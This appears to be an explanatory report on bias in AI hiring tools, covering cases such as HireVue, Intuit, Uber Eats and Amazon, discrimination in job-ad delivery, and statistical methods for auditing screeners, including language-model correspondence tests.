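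HireVue also published an audit it had commissioned from O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA). The auditors concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". They examined one ready-made assessment for people early in their careers, and said this was not a comprehensive audit of the company's algorithms. They advised HireVue to look into possible bias against applicants with different accents. Minority candidates also more often gave very short answers, such as "I don't know", which the software had trouble scoring, so it sent a disproportionate number of minority candidates to human reviewers. This difference in treatment could have helped or hurt them.

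### Can software read emotion from a face?

One objection to emotion-reading software, which the EU now largely bans in workplaces, is that it makes more errors with some groups. The evidence for this is more limited than for speech recognition. *TrustSkin* (Cabanas, Pedro and Mery, 2025) tested a small research model on 2,864 photographs that people had labelled with one of eight emotions. The model's answer matched the label only 40% of the time. The share of each emotion that it recognised differed by up to 11 percentage points between skin-tone groups.

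Only 52 of the photographs showed people with dark skin, an average of six or seven per emotion, so one photograph could change the result for an emotion by about 15 percentage points. The choice of skin tone measure mattered even more. When the model labelled a dark-skinned face as surprised, it was right 83% of the time under one measure and 12% under the other, because the two measures disagreed about whose skin was dark. Cabanas and colleagues compared skin tones but not genders, and they did not test a hiring product. Their results show the risk of relying on small samples more than how much any applicant would be disadvantaged.

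Lisa Feldman Barrett, a Northeastern University professor who studies emotion, told Wired that a face alone does not reveal a person's emotion or character. This objection would apply even if the error rates were equal. On this view, "accuracy" in such tests means agreement with whoever labelled the photograph, who may also have misjudged what the person felt. Merve Hickok, a specialist in AI ethics, said in the SHRM article that expressions vary with culture, context and disability, and that applicants can fake them.

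A vendor could argue that its software doesn't need to detect feelings, only facial movements that correlate with doing the job well. Zuloaga found such a correlation in some customer-facing jobs, where smiling may be part of the work. The argument is reasonable, but the vendor would have to show that the correlation holds for the particular job and for applicants whose faces move differently. HireVue's figure of 4% suggests there was little to gain from analyzing faces.

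### The complaint against Intuit

On 19 March 2025 the ACLU filed a complaint with Colorado's civil rights agency and the EEOC on behalf of a woman it calls D.K., who is Deaf and Pawnee and speaks with a deaf accent. She had worked for several tax seasons at Intuit, which makes tax software, and by 2024 she had led a team of tax workers for three years. When she applied for a promotion to seasonal manager, Intuit required a HireVue video interview.

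The ACLU alleges that D.K. asked for a human captioner so that she could follow the spoken questions. Intuit told her that the HireVue software had subtitles, but there was no option to turn them on when she began the interview, so she relied on her browser's automatic captions. Intuit rejected her in August 2024. In September she received an email advising her to give "more concise and direct answers" and to "practice active listening".

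According to the complaint, HireVue's software probably mistranscribed D.K.'s answers and gave her a lower score as a result. This is an inference, since the complaint includes no transcript or score. The email's return address and generic wording led D.K. to believe that the automated analysis had produced it. HireVue's chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, told HR Dive that "Intuit did not use a HireVue AI-based assessment". Intuit called the allegations "entirely without merit" and said it provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates.

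HireVue says no program scored the interview. If that is true, the main theory about bias in the software fails, but the complaint about captions would still stand because it depends on whether D.K. could understand the questions. Speech recognition could still have hurt her, since the browser's captions made more mistakes when the interviewer used complicated words.

The complaint also describes an earlier problem with a different tool, which Intuit used to measure how closely employees followed a script on customer calls. D.K. says that her scores were low because the software misheard her, and that she learned this at a meeting with her manager. She alleges that Intuit moved her from telephone calls to written chat instead of correcting the measure. Her other ratings were high enough that she still earned a bonus every year. If her account is accurate, this is a clearer example than the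 interview of a transcription error lowering a score, and it affected her in a job she already had.

### Pa Edrissa Manjang and the Uber Eats selfies

Face checks can affect a worker more suddenly. Uber Eats, the food-delivery service, asks couriers to take a selfie in its app and compares the selfie with their profile photo. The Employment Tribunals' *Judgment and Reasons* (2022), from a preliminary hearing in a British discrimination case, records Uber's description of the process.

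A courier could choose a check by computer or by people. If he chose the computer and took the selfie on a dark street, the software might find the two pictures too different and reject a genuine photograph, which is called a false non-match. The selfie then went to three human reviewers. If they also rejected it, Uber recorded a failure and asked him to register anyone who was working in his place. After a second failure, at any later date, Uber deactivated the account unless he won an appeal. Without the app, he could not get work.

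Even a low error rate matters when couriers are checked repeatedly. If the software wrongly rejects one courier's photographs 1% of the time, the chance of at least one wrongful rejection in 43 checks is 1 − 0.99⁴³, or about 35%. At a 2% rate, the chance is about 58%. This calculation treats the checks as independent, and human review should catch some of the errors.

Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier of African descent, lost his Uber Eats account on 30 April 2021. The company told him first that he had shared the account and later that there were "continued mismatches" in his photographs. He replied that the algorithm was racist and asked for a person to look at the pictures. He then brought a race discrimination claim, funded by his union and Britain's equality regulator, the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC).

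Uber argued that the software had never rejected him. Its records showed 43 checks between September 2020 and April 2021. He had chosen the software for 36 of them and passed every one. He had chosen human review for the other seven and failed once, in December 2020. Uber later recovered that photograph and decided that it was dark but probably did show him. It said that it had deactivated his account in April because a pattern of logins suggested two people were using it, and that its staff had given him the wrong explanation. Uber restored his access in September 2021 without telling him.

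Manjang said that the records were incomplete because they left out failed attempts after which the app had asked him to retake selfies. Uber's witness said that the check had not worked in these cases, and that they could not lead to deactivation. An audit of such a tool could miss these failures, because software that can't process a dark photograph may never record the attempt as a failure. Manjang also changed his claim to cover the human reviewers, arguing that they could be racially biased too. If Uber's account is right, people made the only recorded mistake about his face.

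The judge refused to dismiss the case in July 2022, calling Uber's records "only one piece of the puzzle". The decision meant the claim was not hopeless, but it made no finding about the software. The tribunal largely confirmed the decision in 2023 and had scheduled a 17-day final hearing for November 2024, according to the Employment Tribunals' *Reconsideration* (2023). The parties settled in March 2024. BBC News' *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case* reported that Manjang received a payment and was still working for Uber Eats. A presentation by the regulator, the EHRC's *Artificial Intelligence, equality law and human rights*, records that there was no admission of liability. The settlement meant that no tribunal would test whether the software was racially biased, as the law firm BCLP's *UK HR Two Minute Monthly April 2024* (2024) pointed out.

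Even if the records were complete, 36 passes would be weak evidence of how the software treats Black couriers in general. A program that wrongly rejected Manjang 5% of the time would still have about a 16% chance of passing him 36 times in a row. Research on face recognition doesn't settle the question either. Manjang's lawyers cited higher rates of both false matches and false non-matches for ethnic minorities, but the largest gaps in NIST's tests are in false matches, and the error that would lock out a courier is a false non-match.

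### From an error rate to a lost job

A gap in error rates shows that a tool works less well for one group, but not that the group gets fewer jobs, because the errors may not change the scores, and a change in scores may not change any decisions. Suppose that with perfect transcripts, men's and women's interview scores would follow the same bell curve, with an average of 50 and about two-thirds of scores between 40 and 60, but transcription errors take 2.5 points off every woman's score. If the employer advances everyone above 60, it selects 15.9% of the men and 10.6% of the women, an impact ratio of 0.67, which fails the four-fifths rule. If it advances everyone above 40, it selects 84.1% of the men and 77.3% of the women, and the ratio of 0.92 passes.

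To measure how transcription errors affect applicants, a vendor could score each recorded answer twice, once from the automatic transcript and once from a transcript corrected by a person. Any difference in score would come from the transcription, since the applicant and the answer are the same. The employer could then apply its actual cutoff to both sets of scores and count the applicants whose result changes. For face checks, a company could similarly record every attempt, including photographs the software could not process, along with how long each courier was locked out and how much pay they lost.

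Neither step would show whether the interview scores predict good work. For that, an employer would have to compare the scores with later performance, separately for each group. But for deaf applicants and people who stutter, scoring two transcripts of the same interview is more practical than comparing selection rates. A vendor can do it with a single applicant, while few employers interview enough people from these groups to compare rates.

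## How does a hiring system learn bias from past decisions?

Many hiring tools learn from an employer's records which applicants tended to succeed, and score new applicants accordingly. If the employer treated women or minorities unfairly in the past, the tool can repeat that unfairness, even when nobody intends it and the records leave out sex and race. Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool is the best-known example, though there is less public evidence about it than most retellings suggest. Bias can also have other causes. For example, a job advertisement can reach fewer women because other advertisers pay more to reach them.

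### Amazon's recruiting tool

Almost everything publicly known about Amazon's recruiting tool comes from one Reuters article, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), which relied on five anonymous sources who knew the project. They said a team in Edinburgh had built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, that recognised about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The models learned from ten years of résumés, most of them from men, and rated applicants from one to five stars.

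By 2015 Amazon had realised that the ratings for software developers and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and those of graduates of two women's colleges. They favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon edited the models to treat these terms as neutral, but they might still have discriminated in other ways. Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

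Dastin's sources said Amazon's recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone, though retellings often say Amazon used the tool to choose whom to hire. Amazon said the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that recruiters had looked at its recommendations. The article does not identify any woman who lost a job because of the tool, or report how far the ratings fell.

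Dastin's sources also said that the tool often recommended unqualified people and that its results were almost random. Amazon might well have dropped a tool that bad even if it had treated men and women equally, but retellings often also add that Amazon gave up because of the bias, as Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool* does.

The usual explanation for the bias is partly a guess too. According to the ACLU's *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, the tool looked for résumés like those in its training data, and "presumably" few Amazon engineers had attended the two women's colleges. That is plausible, but it depends on what the models were predicting, which Dastin did not report exactly.

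### Copying past decisions

A model trained on mostly male applicants would not necessarily learn to prefer men. Suppose 900 men and 100 women applied to a company, and it hired 10% of each. Nine out of ten hires were men, but knowing an applicant's sex would not help a model predict who was hired. The model would score women lower if the company had hired a smaller share of them than of men. It could also score women lower if it rated new résumés by how closely they resembled the old ones, since most of those came from men.

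Suppose that recruiters interviewed 30% of the applicants whose résumés did not mention a women's club and 15% of equally qualified applicants whose résumés did. A model that predicts the recruiters' choices would give the first group a 30% chance of an interview and the second a 15% chance. If the employer then interviews everyone with a predicted chance above 20% and no one else, it interviews all of the first group and none of the second, which is a wider gap than the recruiters produced.

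A system that predicts sales, length of service or managers' ratings, instead of recruiters' decisions, would avoid copying the recruiters. But managers' ratings may be biased too, and any measure of performance covers only the people the employer hired.

### Too few examples

A model can also be wrong about a group because its training data includes too few members of that group, even if every past decision was fair. Suppose 30% of men and 30% of women would do well in a job, and the employer has records for 1,000 men and ten women. The success rate among the men will almost certainly be between 25% and 35%. But there is about a 15% chance that at most one of the ten women did well, which would suggest a success rate of 10% or less.

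Amazon's project would have been prone to this problem. With 50,000 terms and 500 models, many terms must have appeared on only a few of the résumés for a given job. Some of the penalties may therefore have been due to chance, which would fit the nearly random results.

### Clues that remain after gender is deleted

Deleting gender from résumés removes only one of many clues to an applicant's gender. Suppose half of the applicants are men, and five unrelated details, such as certain verbs or hobbies, are each twice as common on men's résumés as on women's. A résumé with all five is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 times as likely to come from a man as from a woman, so a model could predict from these details alone, with 97% confidence, that the applicant is a man. Removing names would not remove any of these five clues.

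Proxies are not always obvious. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) mentions an audit of a résumé screener in which the two most strongly favoured traits were being named Jared and having played lacrosse in high school. But proxies for a group improve a model's predictions only if that group did worse in its data. If the employer hired men and women at the same rate for the same qualifications, knowing an applicant's gender would not improve the predictions, and guessing it from the verbs in a résumé would not improve them either.

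### The people the employer never hired

Employers find out how well someone works only after hiring them, so a tool's mistakes against a group often persist. In the earlier example, an employer with ten women in its records might conclude that only 10% of women do well. If it then interviews only applicants with a predicted success rate above 20%, it will stop interviewing women, so the estimate will stay at 10%.

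An employer is more likely to correct a mistake in a group's favour. If the model estimates women's success rate at 50%, the employer will hire more of them, see that about 30% do well, and lower the estimate. A system that began with random errors in both directions would therefore tend to keep the errors that prevent people from being hired. The employer might not notice, because the people it hired could be doing fine.

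### A screener that tries unfamiliar candidates

Li and colleagues tested a way to avoid this problem, using 88,666 applications for jobs in areas such as consulting and data science at a large US company. The company's recruiters rejected 95% of applicants based on their résumés, and 90% of first interviews did not lead to a hire.

The researchers built two models that estimated each applicant's chance of being hired if interviewed, and updated those estimates as new results came in. The standard model picked the applicants with the highest estimates. The exploring model added a bonus for uncertainty, to favor applicants it could learn from. If one applicant's estimate is 30% and could plausibly be as high as 33%, while a less familiar type of applicant has an estimate of 25% that could be as high as 45%, the exploring model picks the second. As more results come in for similar people, the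 uncertainty shrinks and so does the bonus.

| Who chose the interviewees | Share of interviewees who were Black or Hispanic | Share of interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Standard model | 4.2% | 32% (estimated) |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% (estimated) |

Both models would have chosen more women than the recruiters did, and a far larger share of their interviewees would have been hired. But the standard model would have more than halved the Black and Hispanic share of interviews, while the exploring model would have more than doubled it. The exploring model had no diversity target, and even when Li and colleagues gave it no data on race, ethnicity or gender, it chose more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters did.

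However, the exploring model also selected groups at unequal rates. Black and Hispanic applicants submitted 13% of all applications. If their share was similar when the models were choosing, their impact ratio was about 0.69 under the recruiters and 0.29 under the standard model. Under the exploring model, everyone else was selected less often, with an impact ratio of about 0.47. All three ways of choosing would fail the four-fifths rule.

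The hire rates for the models are estimates, because the company never interviewed many of the applicants the models picked. Li and colleagues estimated the missing results from those of similar applicants who were interviewed. This method is least reliable for the unfamiliar applicants that the exploring model favours. It would also overestimate their chances if recruiters had spotted weaknesses that the data did not record.

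To check for that, the researchers used the company's random assignment of applicants to recruiters. Applicants who got past strict recruiters did no better than those who got past lenient ones, which suggests that the recruiters were not spotting much that the data missed. Following the exploring model's advice in borderline cases would also have raised the hire rate and the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees.

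A bigger limitation is that "success" meant getting and accepting an offer from the same company. If its interviewers were biased, both models would have learned from that bias. Li and colleagues had job ratings and promotion records for only a small number of hires. In that group, their models' scores correlated more strongly with later performance than those of a model that imitated the recruiters. This is encouraging, but the study tested the models on old applications, and a live trial would be better evidence.

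### Why women may not see a job advertisement

Advertising platforms also learn from past behaviour, mostly clicks rather than hires. Each time a user opens the site, the platform holds an auction among the advertisers who want to reach her. The winner depends on how much each advertiser bids and how likely the platform predicts she is to respond. A job advertisement can therefore fail to reach women because the employer excluded them, because other advertisers outbid it, or because the platform predicted that they would not be interested. The company that runs the platform could also argue that its system was looking for qualified people. Researchers have tested each of these explanations.

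For *Algorithmic Bias?* (2018), Lambrecht and Tucker ran a Facebook advertisement in 191 countries for information about careers in science and technology. They asked Facebook to show it to both men and women, so their targeting doesn't explain why Facebook showed it about 2.5 million times to men and 2.0 million times to women. The gap was widest at ages 35 to 44, where men got 45% more views.

The best explanation for the gap was price, since showing advertisements to women cost more, especially at the ages where the gap was largest. This may be because women are more likely than men to buy something after clicking on an advertisement, as they were in data from an online retailer. If shops pay more to reach women, a careers advertisement with a low bid will reach more men, even if the platform has learned no association between women and science. Women's behaviour did not explain the gap,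 since women who saw the advertisement clicked on it more often than men did (0.167% against 0.131% of views) and there was no shortage of women on the site. The gap was also unrelated to women's education and employment in each country.

Lambrecht and Tucker tried the obvious remedy, separate campaigns for men and women, but the platform rejected the advertisement because US law bars employers from targeting job advertisements at one sex.

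Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, also found that an advertiser's budget affected who saw an advertisement. When they ran the same advertisement with different budgets, the audience ranged from over 55% men on the lowest budgets to under 45% on the highest. They then advertised eleven kinds of job with the same budget, target audience and timing. The audience for the lumber jobs was more than 90% male and more than 70% White, while the audience for the janitor jobs was over 65% female and over 75% Black. All the advertisements faced the same competition, so the differences had to come from their content.

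The researchers also tested whether Facebook was choosing audiences based on users' clicks or its own predictions. They made stereotypically male and female pictures 98% transparent, so people saw only a white square. When they targeted all US users, the invisible "male" pictures still reached an audience that was about 60% men, compared with 45% for the "female" ones. Users could not have been responding to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's software must have classified the images and predicted who would be interested.

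These results don't show whether the platform was selecting people for their qualifications. That could be a defence under Title VII, the main US law against employment discrimination, which makes some allowance for job requirements. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, addressed this question by pairing similar jobs at companies with different workforces. One pair advertised delivery driver jobs at Domino's, where 98% of drivers were men, and Instacart, where more than half were women. If Facebook's system had rated men as better drivers, both advertisements should have reached more men. Instead, the Domino's advertisement reached a larger share of men than the Instacart one did.

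They found the same pattern for software engineers at Nvidia and Netflix, and for sales staff at a car dealer and a jeweller. On Facebook, the gap was statistically significant in all nine trials. When they asked Facebook to reach as many people as possible instead of those likely to apply, the gap was smaller but still significant in seven of nine. In MIT Technology Review's *Facebook's ad algorithms are still excluding women from seeing jobs* (2021), Piotr Sapieżyński, one of Ali's co-authors, said that selling cars and jewellery might need different skills but that the two delivery jobs hardly differed. The design rules out differences in qualifications as an explanation better than differences in interest, since women may be more likely to click on an Instacart advertisement.

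On LinkedIn, only one of the nine trials had a significant gap, and it ran against the stereotype, but the trials were small. In one, the researchers could infer gender for only 900 views. Women received 49% of those views for Domino's and 54% for Instacart, but the sample was too small to distinguish a five-point gap from chance. LinkedIn may well have been fairer than Facebook, but the trials could have missed a modest bias.

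### Has Facebook fixed the problem?

The campaign group Global Witness later ran real job ads on Facebook without targeting either sex. Men made up 96% of the people who saw an ad for mechanics, and women made up 95% of those who saw an ad for nursery nurses. The group got similar results in the Netherlands and France. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Facebook's algorithm reinforced gender stereotypes (Dotto, 2025, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*). A French equality watchdog reached a similar conclusion that October, but Facebook's owner, Meta, rejected it (Reuters, 2025, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*).

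The algorithm may have received gender as a direct input rather than inferring it. Berty Bannor, a lawyer for the Dutch group that brought the complaint, said in an interview that Meta had acknowledged at the hearing that the algorithm used gender, age, location and interests (Anadolu Ajansı, *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, October 2026). She added that the institute did not find age discrimination.

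In the United States, Meta agreed in 2022 to correct the delivery of housing advertisements, and it voluntarily extended the correction to jobs and credit. The system compares the people who have seen an advertisement with those who could have, then raises or lowers bids to bring the two closer. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested it with a hair-product advertisement that they expected Facebook to show mainly to Black women. They ran it with different labels, each on three audiences:

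- With no label, Black users received about 60–65% of the views.
- With an employment or credit label, they received 55–60%.
- With a housing label, they received 43–44%, close to the researchers' estimate of the system's target.

The correction worked well where the settlement required it but did little where Meta had volunteered it. The test used only one advertisement, which was not for a job, so results for real vacancies could differ. Still, employers can't assume that the employment label makes delivery even.

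Across 36 paired runs with six different advertisements, the housing label also reduced the number of people reached by about 10% and raised the cost of reaching them by 12%. In four of six comparisons for the hair product, both groups saw less of the advertisement. When the researchers instead split the budget between groups, they reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system did. *Into the Unknown* (2026) also examines this approach, partly because Meta's system works only on Meta's own platforms. Employers that split their budgets this way may run into the same ban on targeting by sex that stopped Lambrecht and Tucker.

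### What vendors said about removing bias

Many vendors sell their hiring tools as a way to reduce bias. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019; final version 2020) compared what vendors of applicant assessments had disclosed about building their tools and checking them for bias. According to *Applied and Filtered* (2026), the 18 vendors differed substantially in how they validated their tools and how much attention they paid to disparate impact. It also cites a 2020 review by Sánchez-Monedero and colleagues, which found gaps between vendors' claims about discrimination and the evidence they offered.

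Neither finding shows that the tools were biased. Raghavan and colleagues worked from public statements, and a vendor that published little may have tested its product carefully. Even an honest claim to have removed bias may mean only that the vendor equalised selection rates between men and women, without knowing whether the tool picks the women best suited to the job. Adjusting scores by group can also create legal trouble, since it may count as disparate treatment.

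None of this amounts to the exploration that Li and colleagues recommend. They found no sign in industry surveys that any employer was using it.

### Language models without an employer's records

A language model like the one in Gaebler and colleagues' screener needs no hiring records, so it can't copy an employer's past decisions. Its biases come from its original training text and the developer's later training, so an employer's history is a poor predictor of which groups the model will favour. An employer that has hired mostly men could get a model that slightly favours women.

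*Gender Bias in Generative AI-assisted Recruitment Processes* (2026) gives a small example of these broader associations. The researchers gave ChatGPT-5 invented profiles of Italian graduates and asked it to suggest a job, an industry and three adjectives for each person. The jobs and industries did not differ significantly between men and women, but the adjectives did. ChatGPT-5 did not score applicants, so the test does not show whether different adjectives would lead to different hiring decisions.

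If an employer trains a language model on past ratings or puts examples of successful hires in its instructions, the model could learn to prefer people like those the employer already chose. Otherwise, an ordinary language model does not learn from the employer's results. If it underrates a group, and the employer hires members of that group who do well, its scores will not change until somebody changes the model or its instructions.

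## How is a hiring tool audited for bias?

There are two main ways to audit a hiring tool for bias. An outcome audit compares the tool's results across groups of real applicants, for example the shares of men and women it advances. It can find a gap but not the cause, because the groups may differ in experience or skill. A correspondence experiment, a method economists have used to test human recruiters, gives the tool applications that differ only in a name or another cue. It can prove that the cue changed the decision, but it misses any bias that comes from the rest of the application. A tool can pass one test and fail the other, so it is worth doing both where possible.

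### Comparing real applicants

Gaebler and colleagues did both with the 801 Texas teaching applications from their screening demonstration. Of these applicants, 67% were women, 45% were Black, 39% were White and 10% were Hispanic.

They began with an outcome audit of the scores from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, in which the racial gap changed direction with the cutoff. The nearly equal rates at a cutoff of 3 are less reassuring than they look. Only about 5% of applicants scored below 3, so at that cutoff the model selected almost everyone. Even if all of the low scores had gone to Black applicants, the model would still have selected about 89% of them, and their impact ratio would have been 0.89. (The published shares for each score add up to 110%, so the 5% may be slightly off.)

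Differences in qualifications could explain the unequal rates at the higher cutoffs, and equal rates can hide bias. Suppose 40% of the women and 30% of the men in a pool are qualified to advance, but a tool lowers women's scores so that it advances 30% of each group. The impact ratio is 1.0 even though the tool is biased against women.

An outcome audit also requires data on each applicant's race and gender. The researchers had no self-reported data, so a coder judged both from the interview videos. A second coder checked 50 applicants and agreed with the first on gender for 98% and on race for 90%. Wrong labels mix the groups and usually make a gap look smaller. For example, if a tool selects 40% of White applicants and 31% of Black applicants, the impact ratio is 0.78. If one label in ten is wrong in each group, the measured rates become 39.1% and 31.9%, and the ratio rises to 0.82, which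 passes the four-fifths rule.

### Eight versions of each application

For the correspondence experiment, Gaebler and colleagues turned each real application into eight synthetic ones, one for a woman and one for a man from each of four groups (Asian, Black, Hispanic and White). Each language model rated 6,408 of these applications. The experience and interview answers were the same in all eight versions, so differences in qualifications could not explain a difference in average scores.

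The researchers first removed names, titles, pronouns, colleges and details such as mentions of a spouse. They then gave each synthetic applicant a new name, a matching title and pronouns, and one of three similarly ranked Texas universities, chosen at random. To choose the names, they used a statistical model to find the twenty full names most typical of each group in North Carolina's voter file.

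Language models can score the same application differently on different runs. In the researchers' trial runs, scores varied randomly by about half a point on the five-point scale, so a single pair of scores is weak evidence of bias. Averaging over 3,204 applications for each gender reduces this variation to about 0.01 points. The researchers designed the experiment to detect differences of 0.1 points.

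The researchers tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. The models rated the women moderately higher than the men. They also generally rated the Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants higher than the White ones, though this difference varied more between models and was weaker in Mistral's. The journal version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), describes the models as slightly favouring women and non-White candidates. Its *Supplemental Material*, which covers eleven models, reports differences in selection rates of a few percentage points, which were largest at the highest cutoffs.

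The outcome audit could not have established this. Almost all of the eleven models would fail the four-fifths rule at some cutoff, partly because some models gave high scores much more freely than others. Anthropic's Claude Instant gave no Black or Hispanic applicant a 5, so its impact ratio at that cutoff was zero. The paired test found that the models generally favoured minorities a little, but an auditor who saw only that figure might have concluded that Claude Instant was strongly biased against them.

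The researchers then varied the task for GPT-3.5. They reworded the instructions four times and left out the interviews. They also replaced the district with a mostly White one in West Virginia, in case the model was matching teachers to the original district's diverse pupils. The general pattern held each time. However, the study covered only one kind of job and models from 2024 or earlier, and Gaebler and colleagues warn that the result may not hold elsewhere.

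Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B model failed to return a usable score for about a quarter of the applications. The failures were 6.3 percentage points more common for Asian applicants than for White ones. An employer that rejected the unscored applications would create a gap that the average scores don't capture. An audit should therefore report missing results by group.

### What the paired test misses

A correspondence experiment that varies only the names on résumés can miss bias. If a screener deletes all names and pronouns before scoring, the experiment will find no bias, even if the screener marks down graduates of women's colleges or people with employment gaps. Gaebler and colleagues therefore call their method a conservative measure of disparate impact. Their experiment could not detect a penalty for attending a historically Black college because they had replaced every applicant's college.

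If a tool fails the outcome audit but passes the paired test, the next step is to look for proxies and real differences in qualifications. If it fails the paired test, the cue itself affected the scores, regardless of the selection rates.

The format of the test also affects the results. An auditor can ask a model to rate applications one at a time or to choose between several. *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* found that when choosing, most models tended to pick whichever candidate came first. A replication described in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) found that switching between rating and ranking had effects comparable to those of the demographic cues.

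### Calculating the callback gap

When a tool answers yes or no, an auditor can summarise a correspondence experiment with the callback gap:

callback gap = % of White-named applications advanced − % of Black-named applications advanced

In an audit of fourteen models by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5 judged 24,024 pairs of applications for real job postings. The applications in each pair differed only in the name. The model advanced only the applicant with the White-sounding name in 953 pairs and only the one with the Black-sounding name in 443. Since it advanced 91% of all the applications, it must have advanced both applicants in about 21,200 pairs and neither in about 1,400.

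Pairs with the same result for both names add equally to the two percentages and cancel out. The gap therefore depends only on the other 1,396 pairs:

(953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 510 ÷ 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

A positive gap favours White-sounding names. The Texas study found a gap in the opposite direction for GPT-3.5, using a different job, much longer applications and a five-point scale.

McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain the gap. If the name made no difference, each of the 1,396 split pairs would be like a coin toss, equally likely to favour either name. About 698 would favour the White-sounding name, and the count would usually fall within about 37 of that. The actual count was 255 higher. With *b* for the pairs that favoured the White-sounding name and *c* for those that favoured the Black-sounding one, the test statistic is:

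(|*b* − *c*| − 1)² ÷ (*b* + *c*) = (510 − 1)² ÷ 1,396 = 259,081 ÷ 1,396 ≈ 186

Subtracting 1 is a small correction for counting pairs in whole numbers. If names made no difference, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so chance is not a plausible explanation for a value of 186.

### Why repeated job postings need clustered errors

The coin-toss comparison assumes that the result for each pair is independent of the others. Gao and colleagues used 6,006 job postings, with four pairs for each. Something about a posting, such as the employer or the city, might lead the model to favour the same name in all four pairs. Four matching results from one posting would then be weaker evidence than four from different postings. An auditor who ran all 24,024 pairs on one posting would learn very little about how the model treats applicants for other jobs.

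Clustered errors allow for this by treating the posting, rather than the pair, as the unit of evidence. As a rule of thumb, repeated use of a posting multiplies the variance of the estimated gap by:

1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

Here *m* is the number of pairs per posting. The correlation *r* is 0 if pairs from the same posting are no more alike than other pairs, and 1 if they always give the same result. With four pairs per posting and a correlation of 1, the variance is four times as large, so the margin of error doubles. The statistic of 186 would then fall to about 46, which is still far above 3.84. With 100 pairs per posting, even a correlation of 0.1 would more than triple the margin of error.

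Gao and colleagues estimated the margin by resampling whole postings 2,000 times, and got a 95% confidence interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points for GPT-3.5. Treating every pair as independent gives the same interval to two decimal places, so the repeated postings made no difference in this case, but auditors can't know that until they check. In the Texas study, the eight versions of an application shared a résumé and an interview, so the researchers clustered the errors by original application.

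Testing many models or groups raises the chance of a false alarm, where a test finds bias that isn't there. If fourteen unbiased models each face an independent test with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%. A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, which lowers the threshold for each model to 0.36%. Two of the models Gao and colleagues tested had racial gaps that were significant at 5% but not at the stricter threshold. An employer that checks one tool for several races, age groups and jobs needs a similar correction.

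### Real gaps that pass and chance gaps that fail

GPT-3.5 advanced about 92% of the applications with White-sounding names and 90% of those with Black-sounding names. The gap was almost certainly not due to chance, but the impact ratio of 0.98 easily passes the four-fifths rule. The disparity looks larger in the rejection rates, because the model rejected about 8% of applications with White-sounding names and 10% of those with Black-sounding names, or about a quarter more. If a tool advanced only 6% of one group and 4% of another, the same two-point gap would give a ratio of 0.67 and fail the rule.

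Under the federal guidelines, a difference too small to violate the four-fifths rule may still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). The GPT-3.5 gap is clearly statistically significant. Its practical significance is more debatable, but with a gap of 2.12 percentage points, applicants with Black-sounding names would receive about 1,060 fewer callbacks for every 50,000 applications they sent.

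A fair tool can also fail the rule, and often does when the groups are small. If a tool gives every applicant the same 20% chance of advancing, and 50 men and 50 women apply, one sex or the other will have an impact ratio below 0.8 more than half the time. With 500 of each, this happens about 8% of the time, and with 5,000 of each, almost never. *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact* (Roth, Bobko and Switzer, 2006) also found in simulations that the rule often signalled adverse impact when the underlying groups did not differ. The paper then combined the rule with significance tests, which is sensible because the ratio measures the size of a gap and the test measures how easily chance could have produced it.

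The result also depends on which part of the hiring process the auditor examines, because impact ratios multiply from stage to stage. If a résumé screener, a test and an interview each have an impact ratio of 0.9, the ratio for the whole process is 0.73. Three vendors could therefore each truthfully report that their own stage passes, even though the whole process fails.

### Why fairness measures conflict

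Even with plenty of data, a tool usually can't satisfy every reasonable measure of fairness. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified. The table compares three tools. The first advances exactly the qualified applicants. The second advances the best 40 of each sex. The third makes mistakes at the same rate for both sexes, advancing 80% of qualified people and 20% of unqualified people.

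| | Perfect selector | Equal selection rates | Equal error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men advanced | 50 | 40 | 50 |
| Women advanced | 30 | 40 | 38 |
| Impact ratio | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Qualified men rejected | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Qualified women rejected | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Share of advanced men who are qualified | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Share of advanced women who are qualified | 100% | 75% | 63% |

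The perfect selector makes no errors but fails the four-fifths rule badly. The second tool selects men and women at equal rates, but it rejects ten qualified men and advances ten unqualified women. The third tool treats equally qualified men and women alike on average, but it still fails the four-fifths rule, and a larger share of the women it advances than of the men are unqualified.

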